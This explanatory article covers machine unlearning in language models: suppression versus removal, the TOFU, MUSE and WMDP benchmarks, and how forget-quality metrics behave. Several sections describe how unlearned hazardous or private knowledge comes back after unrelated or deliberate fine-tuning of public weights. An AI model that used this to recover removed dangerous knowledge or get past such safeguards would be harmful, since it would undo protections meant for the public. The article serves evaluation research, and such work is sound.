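# Testing whether unlearning survives fine-tuning: forget quality, robust accuracy and the MUSE benchmark

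## What unlearning promises, and why fine-tuning puts it to the test

Machine unlearning means changing a machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Since around 2016, engineers and policymakers have discussed it as a way to honour the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now also want to use it to remove copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining a large model without the data usually costs too much, so they adjust the finished model instead. Many models adjusted this way pass the usual tests but regain the material after some further training, sometimes on an unrelated task.

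### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model is a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. At each position in a training text, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is the same procedure run for a shorter time on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make a general model better at school mathematics.

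*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as spread over many weights and entangled with other knowledge, so that changing one fact can disturb others. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can find and delete a training example in a model's weights the way they could a record in a database. Some training schemes limit how much work a later deletion causes, but a developer has to adopt them before training the original model, and they are very expensive for large language models.

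### Forget set, retain set and the retrained model

An unlearning problem divides the data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. The original model is the model before unlearning, which *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls the target model. The retrained model is a reference model trained without the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning as making the original model behave like the retrained one. Exact unlearning reaches that goal by construction, but methods that need less computation only approximate it, so they have to be tested.

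The retrained model is not a simple standard. It will still answer some questions about the forget set correctly, by guessing or by inferring from the remaining data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey because its training data included people's openly licensed personal photographs. An unlearned model that does much worse on the forget set than the retrained model has therefore overshot the target. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can give quite different answers, which makes a single retrained model a slightly noisy standard. Somebody also has to decide where the forget set ends, such as whether it includes a family photograph with the person in the background.

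### The usual objective, and three ways to pursue it

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the standard objective as follows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model does badly on the forget set, as defined by the method. The retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model does well on the retain set, and is often the ordinary training loss. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. Without the retain term, a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would look like a success.

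**Gradient ascent** reverses training by changing the weights to increase the ordinary loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, and the updates do not weaken once the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon collapses and outputs gibberish.

**NPO** (negative preference optimization) is their repair. It treats each forget-set text as an example of a bad answer and minimises

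$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

averaged over the forget set, where r is the probability that the model now gives the text divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues use, the factor is down to about 0.2 once a passage is a billion times less likely than before.

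**RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, train the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random direction at one chosen layer, which leaves little usable information for the later layers. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the original model's.

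None of these losses measures whether the information is still in the weights, so a method can lower its loss without erasing anything. Gradient ascent and NPO make certain texts improbable, and RMU scrambles the model's intermediate activations.

### Suppression and removal

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the harmless example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. Suppose that after unlearning, a model answers at random or declines to answer. Two different states of the weights could explain this, and a user can't tell them apart by asking the question. If the knowledge is suppressed, the link to 1948 is still in the weights, but something else keeps it out of the answer. If the knowledge has been removed, nothing in the weights depends on the right year, so the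 unlearned model would have been the same, chance aside, had the founding year been 1949.

Bogen and colleagues use "removal" and "suppression" a little differently. Removal mainly means taking documents out of the training data, while suppression covers anything that keeps content out of the outputs, including filters that leave the model unchanged. They classify most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression. Shankar and colleagues add a level in between, where the knowledge is weaker in the model's internal representations but still partly recoverable. They conclude that none of the methods they reviewed matches a retrained model.

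In an early test, however, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answers off the activations of models that had undergone RMU. The probe did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the knowledge was out of reach. Deeb and Roger object that a probe reads activations, and that the weights can hold information it does not find. Their own experiments support this, because after fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts, the models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on other facts that could not be guessed from the first ones. This result is more convincing, since a probe that finds nothing may just be too weak.

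### What the unlearning is for

Whether suppression is good enough depends on why someone wants the data gone.

Privacy requests concern particular records. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, though lawyers still dispute how it applies to trained models. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to reply to a deletion request, with one extension allowed. Revealing that someone's record was in the training data can itself harm them. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record helped train a diagnostic model. Anyone who learns that the record was used also learns something about the patient's health. The relevant evidence is therefore a membership test, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data. Its results are compared with those for the retrained model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in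 *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning because the target is a set of identifiable data points.

Copyright complaints tend to be about outputs, so an evaluator can give the model the opening of a passage and measure how closely the continuation follows the book. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression a sufficient defence in this case, assuming the other party can only query the model. A low overlap score does not settle the legal question, however. US courts look for "substantial similarity", which has no formula, and they permit some copying, for example in parody.

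When knowledge is dangerous, the developer wants to prevent anyone from getting it out of the model, whichever documents it came from. Li and colleagues therefore do not let the unlearning method train on the test questions, so it has to generalise from a limited sample of texts to a whole field. Deeb and Roger point out that membership tests are of little use here, because a model can lack a particular document and still contain the fact. Unlearning has to stop a determined person from bringing the knowledge back, so Shankar and colleagues demand full equivalence to a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues doubt that even this would be enough, because high-school chemistry is enough to derive some toxic molecules and a user can paste missing information into the prompt.

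### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks recur in this field, and they match the three purposes fairly well. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 pairs per author, then sets the task of unlearning 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and scores an unlearned model on six criteria that reflect the interests of data owners and of the companies that run models. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. On the biology questions, RMU lowered the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a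 broad test of general knowledge, by one percentage point.

The benchmarks differ in how the model acquired the knowledge to be forgotten. TOFU and MUSE add it by fine-tuning, so an evaluator can repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set and, with little compute, get a retrained model, which is the best standard for comparison. WMDP tests knowledge from pretraining, which hardly any evaluator has the resources to repeat. But TOFU and MUSE are less realistic. Fan and colleagues found that their preparatory fine-tuning already makes models noticeably worse at following instructions, which makes the side effects of unlearning harder to measure. Deeb and Roger also suspect that tests on fine-tuned knowledge make unlearning look more robust than it is.

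### Why later training matters

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, point out that unlearning is rarely the last change made to a model, because companies routinely fine-tune models for their own tasks. To test the effect, they applied the unlearning methods NPO and RMU to Zephyr-7B with WMDP as the target, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on either GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or AGNews (news articles). Before fine-tuning, both models got most of the WMDP biology questions wrong. As they improved at the new task, the correct answers came back, although the new data contained no biology and nobody was trying to recover the lost knowledge. RMU looked better than NPO before fine-tuning but lost its effect faster.

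Fan and colleagues, a group that shares three members with the first, later reported nearly the opposite ranking. In their comparison, the family of methods that includes RMU was more resistant to unrelated fine-tuning, while the family that includes NPO was more resistant to relearning, which means further training on the forget set, part of it, or related text. They started from a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared twelve methods, some with added protection. It is probably safest to assume that such rankings do not carry over between set-ups, and that resistance to one kind of training is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

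The second reason to test is that people may deliberately try to recover what a model has unlearned. Anyone can download a model with public weights and train it, and Barez and colleagues note that companies selling fine-tuning as an online service give their customers a similar opportunity. A company can add output filters to a model it runs itself, but public weights come without them. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had unlearned TOFU authors through gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the answers when fine-tuned on the forget set. Any model will learn a text from training on it, so the paper's retrained model is the useful comparison, and it resisted better than all of the unlearned ones.

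### The order of a test

An evaluator who wants to find out what a method has achieved works in roughly this order:

1. Settle the purpose. It determines which scores matter and whether suppression would be acceptable.
2. Score the original model, the unlearned model and, if there is one, the retrained model before any further training. Cover the abilities that should have survived as well as the forget set, since a model that produces garbled text will also fail every question about the forget set.
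3. Vary the questions. A model may fail a multiple-choice item and still give the answer in free text, or the reverse.
4. Choose the fine-tuning data and the amount of training. An unrelated task represents ordinary adaptation, and material from or close to the forget set represents an attempt at recovery.
5. Fine-tune the unlearned model and the comparison models with the same settings, and check that they have learned the new task. A run too weak to teach them anything is no test of the unlearning.
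6. Score all the models again. If forgotten material has come back, establish whether the fine-tuning data could have taught it before concluding that it was in the weights all along.

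## Forget quality: two different measures with one name

Evaluators often measure forget quality before any fine-tuning, but two unrelated measures go by that name. In TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained model. Wang and colleagues use the term for the share of forget-set questions that the unlearned model gets wrong. Both measures run from 0 to 1 and should rise as unlearning improves, so they are easy to confuse.

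### The TOFU questions

Maini and colleagues needed a forget set that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. When they asked GPT-4 to invent authors, most were born in the 1970s and wrote books with words like "echoes" or "whispers" in the title. They therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and a few other details in advance, and had GPT-4 write the questions and answers based on them. The three forget sets cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the 200 authors, or 40, 200 and 400 of the 4,000 questions.

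A model nearly memorizes the material after five passes through the data. Llama-2-7B's answers reproduced 36% of the reference wording before this fine-tuning and 98% after it.

### The truth ratio

For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator computes a truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong answers and the right one:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

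Here q is the question, ã is a paraphrase of the right answer, and â₁ to â₅ are five wrong answers in the same format. P(a | q) is the probability the model gives the whole answer, and |a| is the answer's length in tokens. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. The exponent 1/|a| corrects for this by turning the product into a per-token average (the geometric mean).

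One of the questions is which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The paraphrased right answer is that her primary literary genre is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is the same sentence with "romance" in place of "historical fiction". If a model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, the truth ratio is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A low ratio means that the model still assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones, and a ratio near 1 means that it assigns them about the same probability.

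Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact sentences in the training data. The paraphrase is meant to detect a model that has stopped producing such a sentence but still favours the fact in other words. They decided against testing the probability of the right answer directly because it can differ a lot between retrained models.

### From truth ratios to a p-value

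Even the retrained model will favour some right answers by luck, so TOFU compares the whole set of truth ratios from the unlearned model with the set from the retrained model. The tool for this is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Here is an invented example with only five questions, and each model's ratios in ascending order:

| Model | Truth ratios |
|---|---|
| Unlearned | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 1.10 |
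| Retrained | 0.65, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00, 1.20 |

1. Pick a value and work out what share of each model's ratios lies at or below it. At 0.60 the share is three fifths for the unlearned model and zero for the retrained model, a gap of 0.6.
2. Do the same at every other value and keep the largest gap, called D. In this example no gap exceeds 0.6, so D = 0.6.
3. Work out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. There are 252 ways to deal the ten ratios into two groups of five, and 90 of them give a gap of 0.6 or more. The p-value is 90/252, or about 0.36.

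TOFU treats a p-value above 0.05 as a pass, meaning that the test detects no significant difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one. Maini and colleagues checked that the test gives sensible results at the extremes. Comparing two models fine-tuned on the same 90% of the authors gave p = 0.90 on questions about those authors. On questions about the other 10%, comparing a model fine-tuned on that 10% with one that wasn't gave p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

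They chose this test over a t-test because a t-test compares only averages, and two sets of ratios can have the same average but be distributed very differently. Their test assumes independent samples, but both models answer the same questions, so p is better read as a score than as an exact probability.

### What a high p-value leaves open

The five-question example passes easily, although four of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.70 and only one of the retrained model's is. With so few questions, the test would detect a difference only if the two sets did not overlap. A high p-value means that the test detected no difference, and a weak test often misses differences that exist.

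Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, give an approximation that makes the dependence on the number of questions n explicit:

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

For a gap of D = 0.3, this gives p ≈ 0.055 with the 40 questions of the 1% forget set, which is a pass, and p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ with the 200 questions of the 5% set, which is a fail. To pass, a method has to keep the gap below about 0.30 on the 1% set, 0.14 on the 5% set and 0.10 on the 10% set.

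The effect is clear in a model that has had no unlearning. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports −log p values of 2.9, 12.2 and 20.8 on the three forget sets for Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on all the authors. In base-10 logarithms, the first and last are p-values of about 0.001 with 40 questions and about 2 × 10⁻²¹ with 400, even though the model has learned all the authors about equally well.

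P-values from different forget sets are therefore not comparable. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports average p-values of 0.81, 0.24 and 0.00 for NPO on the three sets, using Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this decline may come from the difficulty of forgetting more authors at once, but part comes from the test becoming more sensitive, and the p-values alone don't show how much each contributes.

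The p-values also vary a lot within one forget set. Block and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds on the 5% set. One method, which trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know", had p-values from 0.22 to 0.92. Their p-values for NPO ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, while Kim and colleagues reported an average of 0.24 for the same method, forget set and model size. Block and colleagues had chosen the training settings that gave the highest p-value, which probably explains much of the difference. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moves the measure to an appendix, on the grounds that it is highly sensitive and often too low for clear comparisons.

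A broken model can pass too. TOFU therefore pairs forget quality with model utility, the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining fictional authors, real authors and general facts. Because the mean is harmonic, one very poor result pulls the whole score down. In Block and colleagues' experiments on the 5% set, RMU reached p-values between 0.39 and 0.63 with a model utility of 0.000 on every seed. They had chosen the settings by p-value alone, which for RMU meant choosing a ruined model. Collapse can also produce a very low p-value. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, found that gradient ascent on the 5% set produced gibberish and a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹. This is the lowest value possible with 200 questions and means that the two sets of truth ratios did not overlap.

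The method that Turani and colleagues propose shows that a high p-value is compatible with no removal at all. It does not change the weights, so all the knowledge is still there, and as Turani and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with access to the weights can get the original model back. Instead, when a question resembles the forget set, a separate program shifts the model's activations away from directions associated with the forgotten authors. On the 1% set, this gave p = 0.77 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.92 for one with three billion, well above every competing method that left the model coherent. On the 5% set, where the test is more sensitive, the same method scored only 0.001 and 0.004.

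Cruder forms of suppression do not pass the forget quality test. Turani and colleagues also tried instructing the model to refuse any question that resembled the forget set. The p-value stayed at 0.003 on the 1% set, because the truth ratio uses the probabilities of the listed answers and a refusal barely changes those.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) proposes a way to test such metrics. It checks how well a metric separates 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, and then how the metric responds to later changes in unlearned models. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies this kind of check to 20 metrics, including the truth ratio without the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the truth ratio scored 0.947 for separating the groups, 0.996 for stability when the weights are stored at lower precision, and only 0.234 for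 relearning. A metric scores low on relearning if unlearned models regain the material faster, by that metric, than a retrained model learns it. The truth ratio seems to be a good guide to whether a model has trained on the forget set, but a poor one to whether unlearning will survive further training.

### The choice of reference answers

The truth ratio also depends on which sentences the evaluator uses as answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and used gradient ascent to unlearn the two authors in the 1% set. They computed forget quality first with the usual paraphrases and then with the original answers, which the model had trained on. They report the logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0.

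With the paraphrases, the score rose from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 after, a large apparent improvement. With the original answers, the unlearned model scored −31.05, and it could still recite some of them word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

The example is a little weaker than it looks. The paraphrases made a failed attempt look much better than it was, but its score of −5.03 is still below the 0.05 threshold needed to pass. The paper describes its scores as base-10 logarithms, but with 40 questions these cannot fall below −22.7, so the scores are probably natural logarithms, which would put the threshold at −3.0.

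Cho and colleagues argue that adding more reference answers would not solve the problem, since a fact can come back in countless wordings. They propose a measure called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), which lets the models supply the answers:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log \frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log \frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right]$$

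Here c is the question, p_r is the retrained model and p_u is the unlearned model. The evaluator draws 100 answers from the retrained model and measures how much less probable they are under the unlearned model, then does the same with the models swapped. FADE is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it has no upper limit. Retrained models also differ from one another, so Cho and colleagues compared several trained with different seeds and used the result as the lowest score a method could realistically reach.

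None of the five unlearning methods they tried came close to it. With gradient ascent, the model moved further from the retrained one as unlearning went on. Their examples show why. When asked about the profession of one forgotten author's father, the retrained models made similar guesses, such as videographer or dermatologist. After gradient ascent on the 10% set, the model just repeated "narratives". Another method had near-perfect forget quality on that set, but its model answered the same question with a string of "the".

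FADE is the stricter test of whether two models behave alike, but it requires a retrained model, and a high value does not show whether the unlearned model has retained too much knowledge or become incoherent. It also compares only behaviour, so a model that retained the knowledge but produced the same outputs as the retrained model would score zero. The evaluator would still have to fine-tune the model to detect that knowledge.

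### Forget quality as an error rate

The measure that Wang and colleagues use is much simpler:

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \text{accuracy on the forget-set questions}$$

This measure requires no retrained model, so it also works for knowledge learned in pretraining. On WMDP, the paper's main benchmark, the target is a forget quality of about 0.75, which is what a model gets by guessing among the four options.

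Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scores 0.36 on the biology questions. RMU raises this to 0.68. It helps to express the change as a share of the distance between the original score and chance:

$$\frac{0.68 - 0.36}{0.75 - 0.36} \approx 0.82$$

RMU has taken the model about 82% of the way to random guessing. The table applies the same calculation to other results. Neither group reports the last column, which is calculated from the published scores.

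| Reported by | Model and method | Before | After | Share of the way to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, RMU | 0.36 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, NPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 0.28 | 0.73 | 96% |
| Kim and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, RMU | 0.35 | 0.55 | 49% |

The first and last rows are for the same method and model, but one result is far closer to chance than the other. Each error rate comes from one unlearning run, and another group using different settings may get a different rate.

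A score well above 0.75 means the model is suppressing knowledge it still has, not that it has unlearned more. If a model gets 90% of the questions wrong, it does worse than guessing, so something in it must still depend on which option is correct and steer it away from that option. Small excesses can be due to luck, since a guessing model will usually score between 0.72 and 0.78 on a set of 1,000 questions.

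A score near 0.75 does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. A model that always picks the first option would get about that score if the right answers were spread evenly over the four positions, whatever it knew. A model that does lack the knowledge may score below 0.75 because it can rule out implausible options, so guessing is only a substitute for the missing retrained model.

As with the p-value, the evaluator has to check general ability as well as the error rate. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by less than one point. Random answers or gibberish would have lowered it far more, so in this case the errors are specific to the forget set.

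### Which measure fits which test

The p-value suits tests of whether an unlearned model behaves like a retrained one, which is the standard for privacy requests. These tests need a retrained model as a reference, so an evaluator working with a model family without TOFU versions has to train one first, as Turani and colleagues did for the Gemma and Qwen models. If the test includes fine-tuning the unlearned model, the retrained model has to be fine-tuned in the same way, because the extra training shifts its truth ratios too.

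The error rate works well for testing whether a model can still answer questions about a subject, especially when the knowledge comes from pretraining. It takes so little compute that researchers can measure it repeatedly during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' robust accuracy is an average of such scores.

One measure cannot be converted into the other. An error rate of 0.68 means the model answers 68% of questions wrongly, whereas a p-value of 0.68 means a test found no difference between two models. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B already has an error rate of 0.36 on WMDP, while a model that has learned the TOFU authors can have a p-value as low as 10⁻²¹. Raising the error rate from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the number of wrong answers, but a p-value of 0.8 is not twice as good as one of 0.4, because both are passes.

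Some papers give the name a third or fourth meaning. In *Opt-Out* (2024), forget quality is the harmonic mean of three scores on the forget set, including the truth ratio. *OFMU* (2025) defines it as the drop in accuracy or likelihood on the forget set, and uses "unlearning accuracy" for one minus accuracy in its image experiments. A forget quality figure is therefore hard to interpret without the paper's definition.

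## The MUSE benchmark: six criteria and how to read the scores

A model can stop reproducing an article but still answer questions about its content, or do neither but still show signs of having been trained on it. A single forget quality score cannot distinguish these cases, so MUSE, which Shi, Lee and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, scores six criteria separately. Three cover what data owners expect, which is that the model does not reproduce the text, answer questions about it or reveal that the text was in its training data. The other three cover what the company running the model needs, which is that unlearning leaves other knowledge intact, works on large forget sets and works when requests arrive one after another.

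### The corpora and the models

MUSE has two parts, News and Books. News consists of BBC articles collected after August 2023, which Shi and colleagues divided at random into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that no model trains on. In Books, the forget set comes from the Harry Potter novels and the retain set from a fan wiki about them, so the model should forget the novels but still know the characters and spells. The holdout set is other text from the novels.

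For each part, MUSE started from a base model that had not been trained on the material. Llama-2-7B came out before the BBC articles, and ICLM-7B's pretraining data did not include the novels. MUSE fine-tuned the base model on the forget and retain sets together to get the original model, and on the retain set alone to get the retrained model. Some unlearning methods also need retain data, and they get a separate portion so that they do not train on the texts used to compute the retain score.

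The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the forget sets, even in its revised version of July 2024. The standard News set has 0.8 million tokens, and an extended version for the scaling test has 3.3 million. The Books set has 1.1 million, but one table lists it as 3.3 million, evidently the figure for extended News. The MUSE project page gives a total of 6.5 million tokens, which matches the combined size of the forget and retain sets only if the extended News set is counted.

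GPT-4 wrote each question from an excerpt of 2,048 tokens. The question had to be answerable only from that excerpt, with a short answer copied from it word for word. Shi and colleagues discarded any pair whose answer did not appear in the excerpt. One News question is about the position to which the MP Stuart McDonald has been appointed, and the answer is "The SNP's new treasurer".

### VerbMem and KnowMem

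VerbMem measures word-for-word reproduction. The evaluator gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares its continuation with the real one:

$$\text{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\; x_{[l+1:]}\big)$$

Here D_f is the forget set, x_[:l] is the first l tokens of a passage, f(x_[:l]) is the model's continuation and x_[l+1:] is the true one. KnowMem applies the same comparison to answers:

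$$\text{KnowMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(q,a) \in D_f} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\; a\big)$$

where q is a question and a is the reference answer. By default, Shi and colleagues' code generates up to 128 tokens for VerbMem and 32 for KnowMem, always choosing the most probable next token.

ROUGE stands for ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If this sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is

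$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

This is the F1 version, the harmonic mean of L/m and L/n. MUSE multiplies the average by 100.

In one of the Books questions, Aunt Petunia tells her son that there is "more in the frying pan", which is five words. If a model answers "There is more bacon in the pan", the common sequence is "more in the pan", and the score is 2 × 4/(7 + 5), or 67 on the MUSE scale. The wrong answer "A seat in the garden" still scores 40, because it shares "in the". A correct answer can score even lower. One News question asks what percentage of Israel's arms imports came from the United States, and the reference answer is "69%". A model that replies "The US supplied 69% of Israel's arms imports" scores only 22, because the reference answer is a single word. A model that starts giving longer or shorter answers can therefore appear to have forgotten or remembered the material.

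### Membership inference and PrivLeak

Membership tests, also called membership inference attacks, work because models usually assign higher probabilities to texts from their training data than to similar texts outside it. MUSE uses Min-K% Prob, which considers only the K% of tokens in a text that the model gave the lowest probabilities. K is 40 by default.

In a ten-token sentence, that means the four least expected tokens. Suppose a model hasn't trained on the sentence and gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. The average of their negative logarithms is about 2.5. After the model trains on the sentence, the four lowest probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, with an average of 0.3. It makes sense to focus on the least expected tokens because a model can often predict words like "the" and "of" even in a text it has never seen.

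The evaluator computes this surprise score for every text in the forget and holdout sets, then compares the two sets using the AUC (area under the curve). In MUSE, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forget text has a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen holdout text. For example, if three forget texts score 0.4, 0.9 and 2.6 and three holdout texts score 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, the forget text scores higher in two of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 2/9, or about 0.22.

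An AUC near 0 means the forget set still looks like training data, and an AUC near 0.5 means the attack cannot distinguish it from unseen text. This reverses the usual convention, in which a successful attack scores near 1. The paper's wording suggests the usual convention, but the code treats the forget set as non-members, and the published scores match the code.

PrivLeak expresses the distance from the retrained model:

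$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}} \times 100\%$$

Shi and colleagues give the retrained model's AUC on News as 0.47. With that value:

- An AUC of 0 gives (0 − 0.47)/0.47, or −100%. The unlearned model still finds the forget set far too familiar, which they call under-unlearning.
- An AUC of 0.47 gives 0%, the ideal score.
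- An AUC of 0.98 gives (0.98 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +108%. The model now finds the forget set more surprising than text it has never seen, which they call over-unlearning.

Over-unlearning also reveals membership, because it makes the deleted text less likely under the model than ordinary unseen text would be. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) treats this as a privacy problem in its own right, since evidence of a deletion shows an observer that the data was in the training set and that someone asked for its removal.

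A score between −5% and +5% counts as a pass, a narrow band. The paper gives the retrained model's AUC as 0.47 in the text and 0.48 in a figure, and the published scores imply about 0.476. To pass, the unlearned model's AUC must therefore be between about 0.45 and 0.50. An AUC of exactly 0.5, where the attack does no better than chance, gives a score of about +5% and may pass or fail depending on rounding.

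The PrivLeak scale also differs between the two parts of the benchmark. The original model scores −99.8% on News but −57.5% on Books, even though it can recite almost everything. A PrivLeak of −58% on Books therefore means no improvement over the original model.

### Utility, scale and repeated requests

MUSE measures utility by applying KnowMem to questions about the retain set. The score should stay as high as the retrained model's. It covers only knowledge close to the forget set, such as other BBC articles from the same period, and is weak evidence of abilities like arithmetic or translation.

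The remaining two criteria have no formula of their own, so an evaluator repeats the unlearning under harder conditions and tracks how a score changes. To test scaling, Shi and colleagues enlarged the News forget set in four steps from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and the retain score fell as the set grew. To test repeated requests, they split the 3.3 million tokens into four batches and unlearned them one after another. The retain score tended to fall sharply with each further request.

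Repeated requests matter because a company cannot always wait and combine them. Shi and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart when the law requires the company to comply within 30 days. The tests of larger and repeated requests both covered gradient ascent, NPO and their variants. But they measured only the retain score, so they do not show whether forgetting weakens under those requests.

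### The original results on News

Shi and colleagues tested eight methods. Six of them use gradient ascent (GA) or NPO, either alone or with one of two additions to protect the retain set, GDR or KLR. GDR continues ordinary training on retain data, while KLR keeps the model's predictions on that data close to those of the original model.

The other two methods first train the original model further on the forget set until it overfits. Task Vector calculates how this changed the weights and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. WHP (named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter*) doesn't change the original weights, but each time the model generates a token, it lowers the probability of the tokens that the overfitted model favours more strongly than the original does.

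| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak (%) | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GA + GDR | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| GA + KLR | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + GDR | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + KLR | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task Vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
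| WHP | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

The MUSE paper labels WHP's PrivLeak on News as under-unlearning, but a score of +109.6% is over-unlearning by the paper's definition. The text also gives the utility loss as 24.2% to 100%, but the table includes smaller losses and a slight gain for Task Vector.

Shi and colleagues count a VerbMem or KnowMem score as a success if it is no higher than the retrained model's. By that rule, gradient ascent and NPO do perfectly on both. But the retrained model, which never saw the articles, scores 20.8 on VerbMem, because any fluent continuation of a news story shares some words with the real one. To average 0.0, as gradient ascent and NPO do, a model has to produce continuations that share practically no words with the originals, not even "the" or "and", which is impossible over hundreds of words if the model still writes English.

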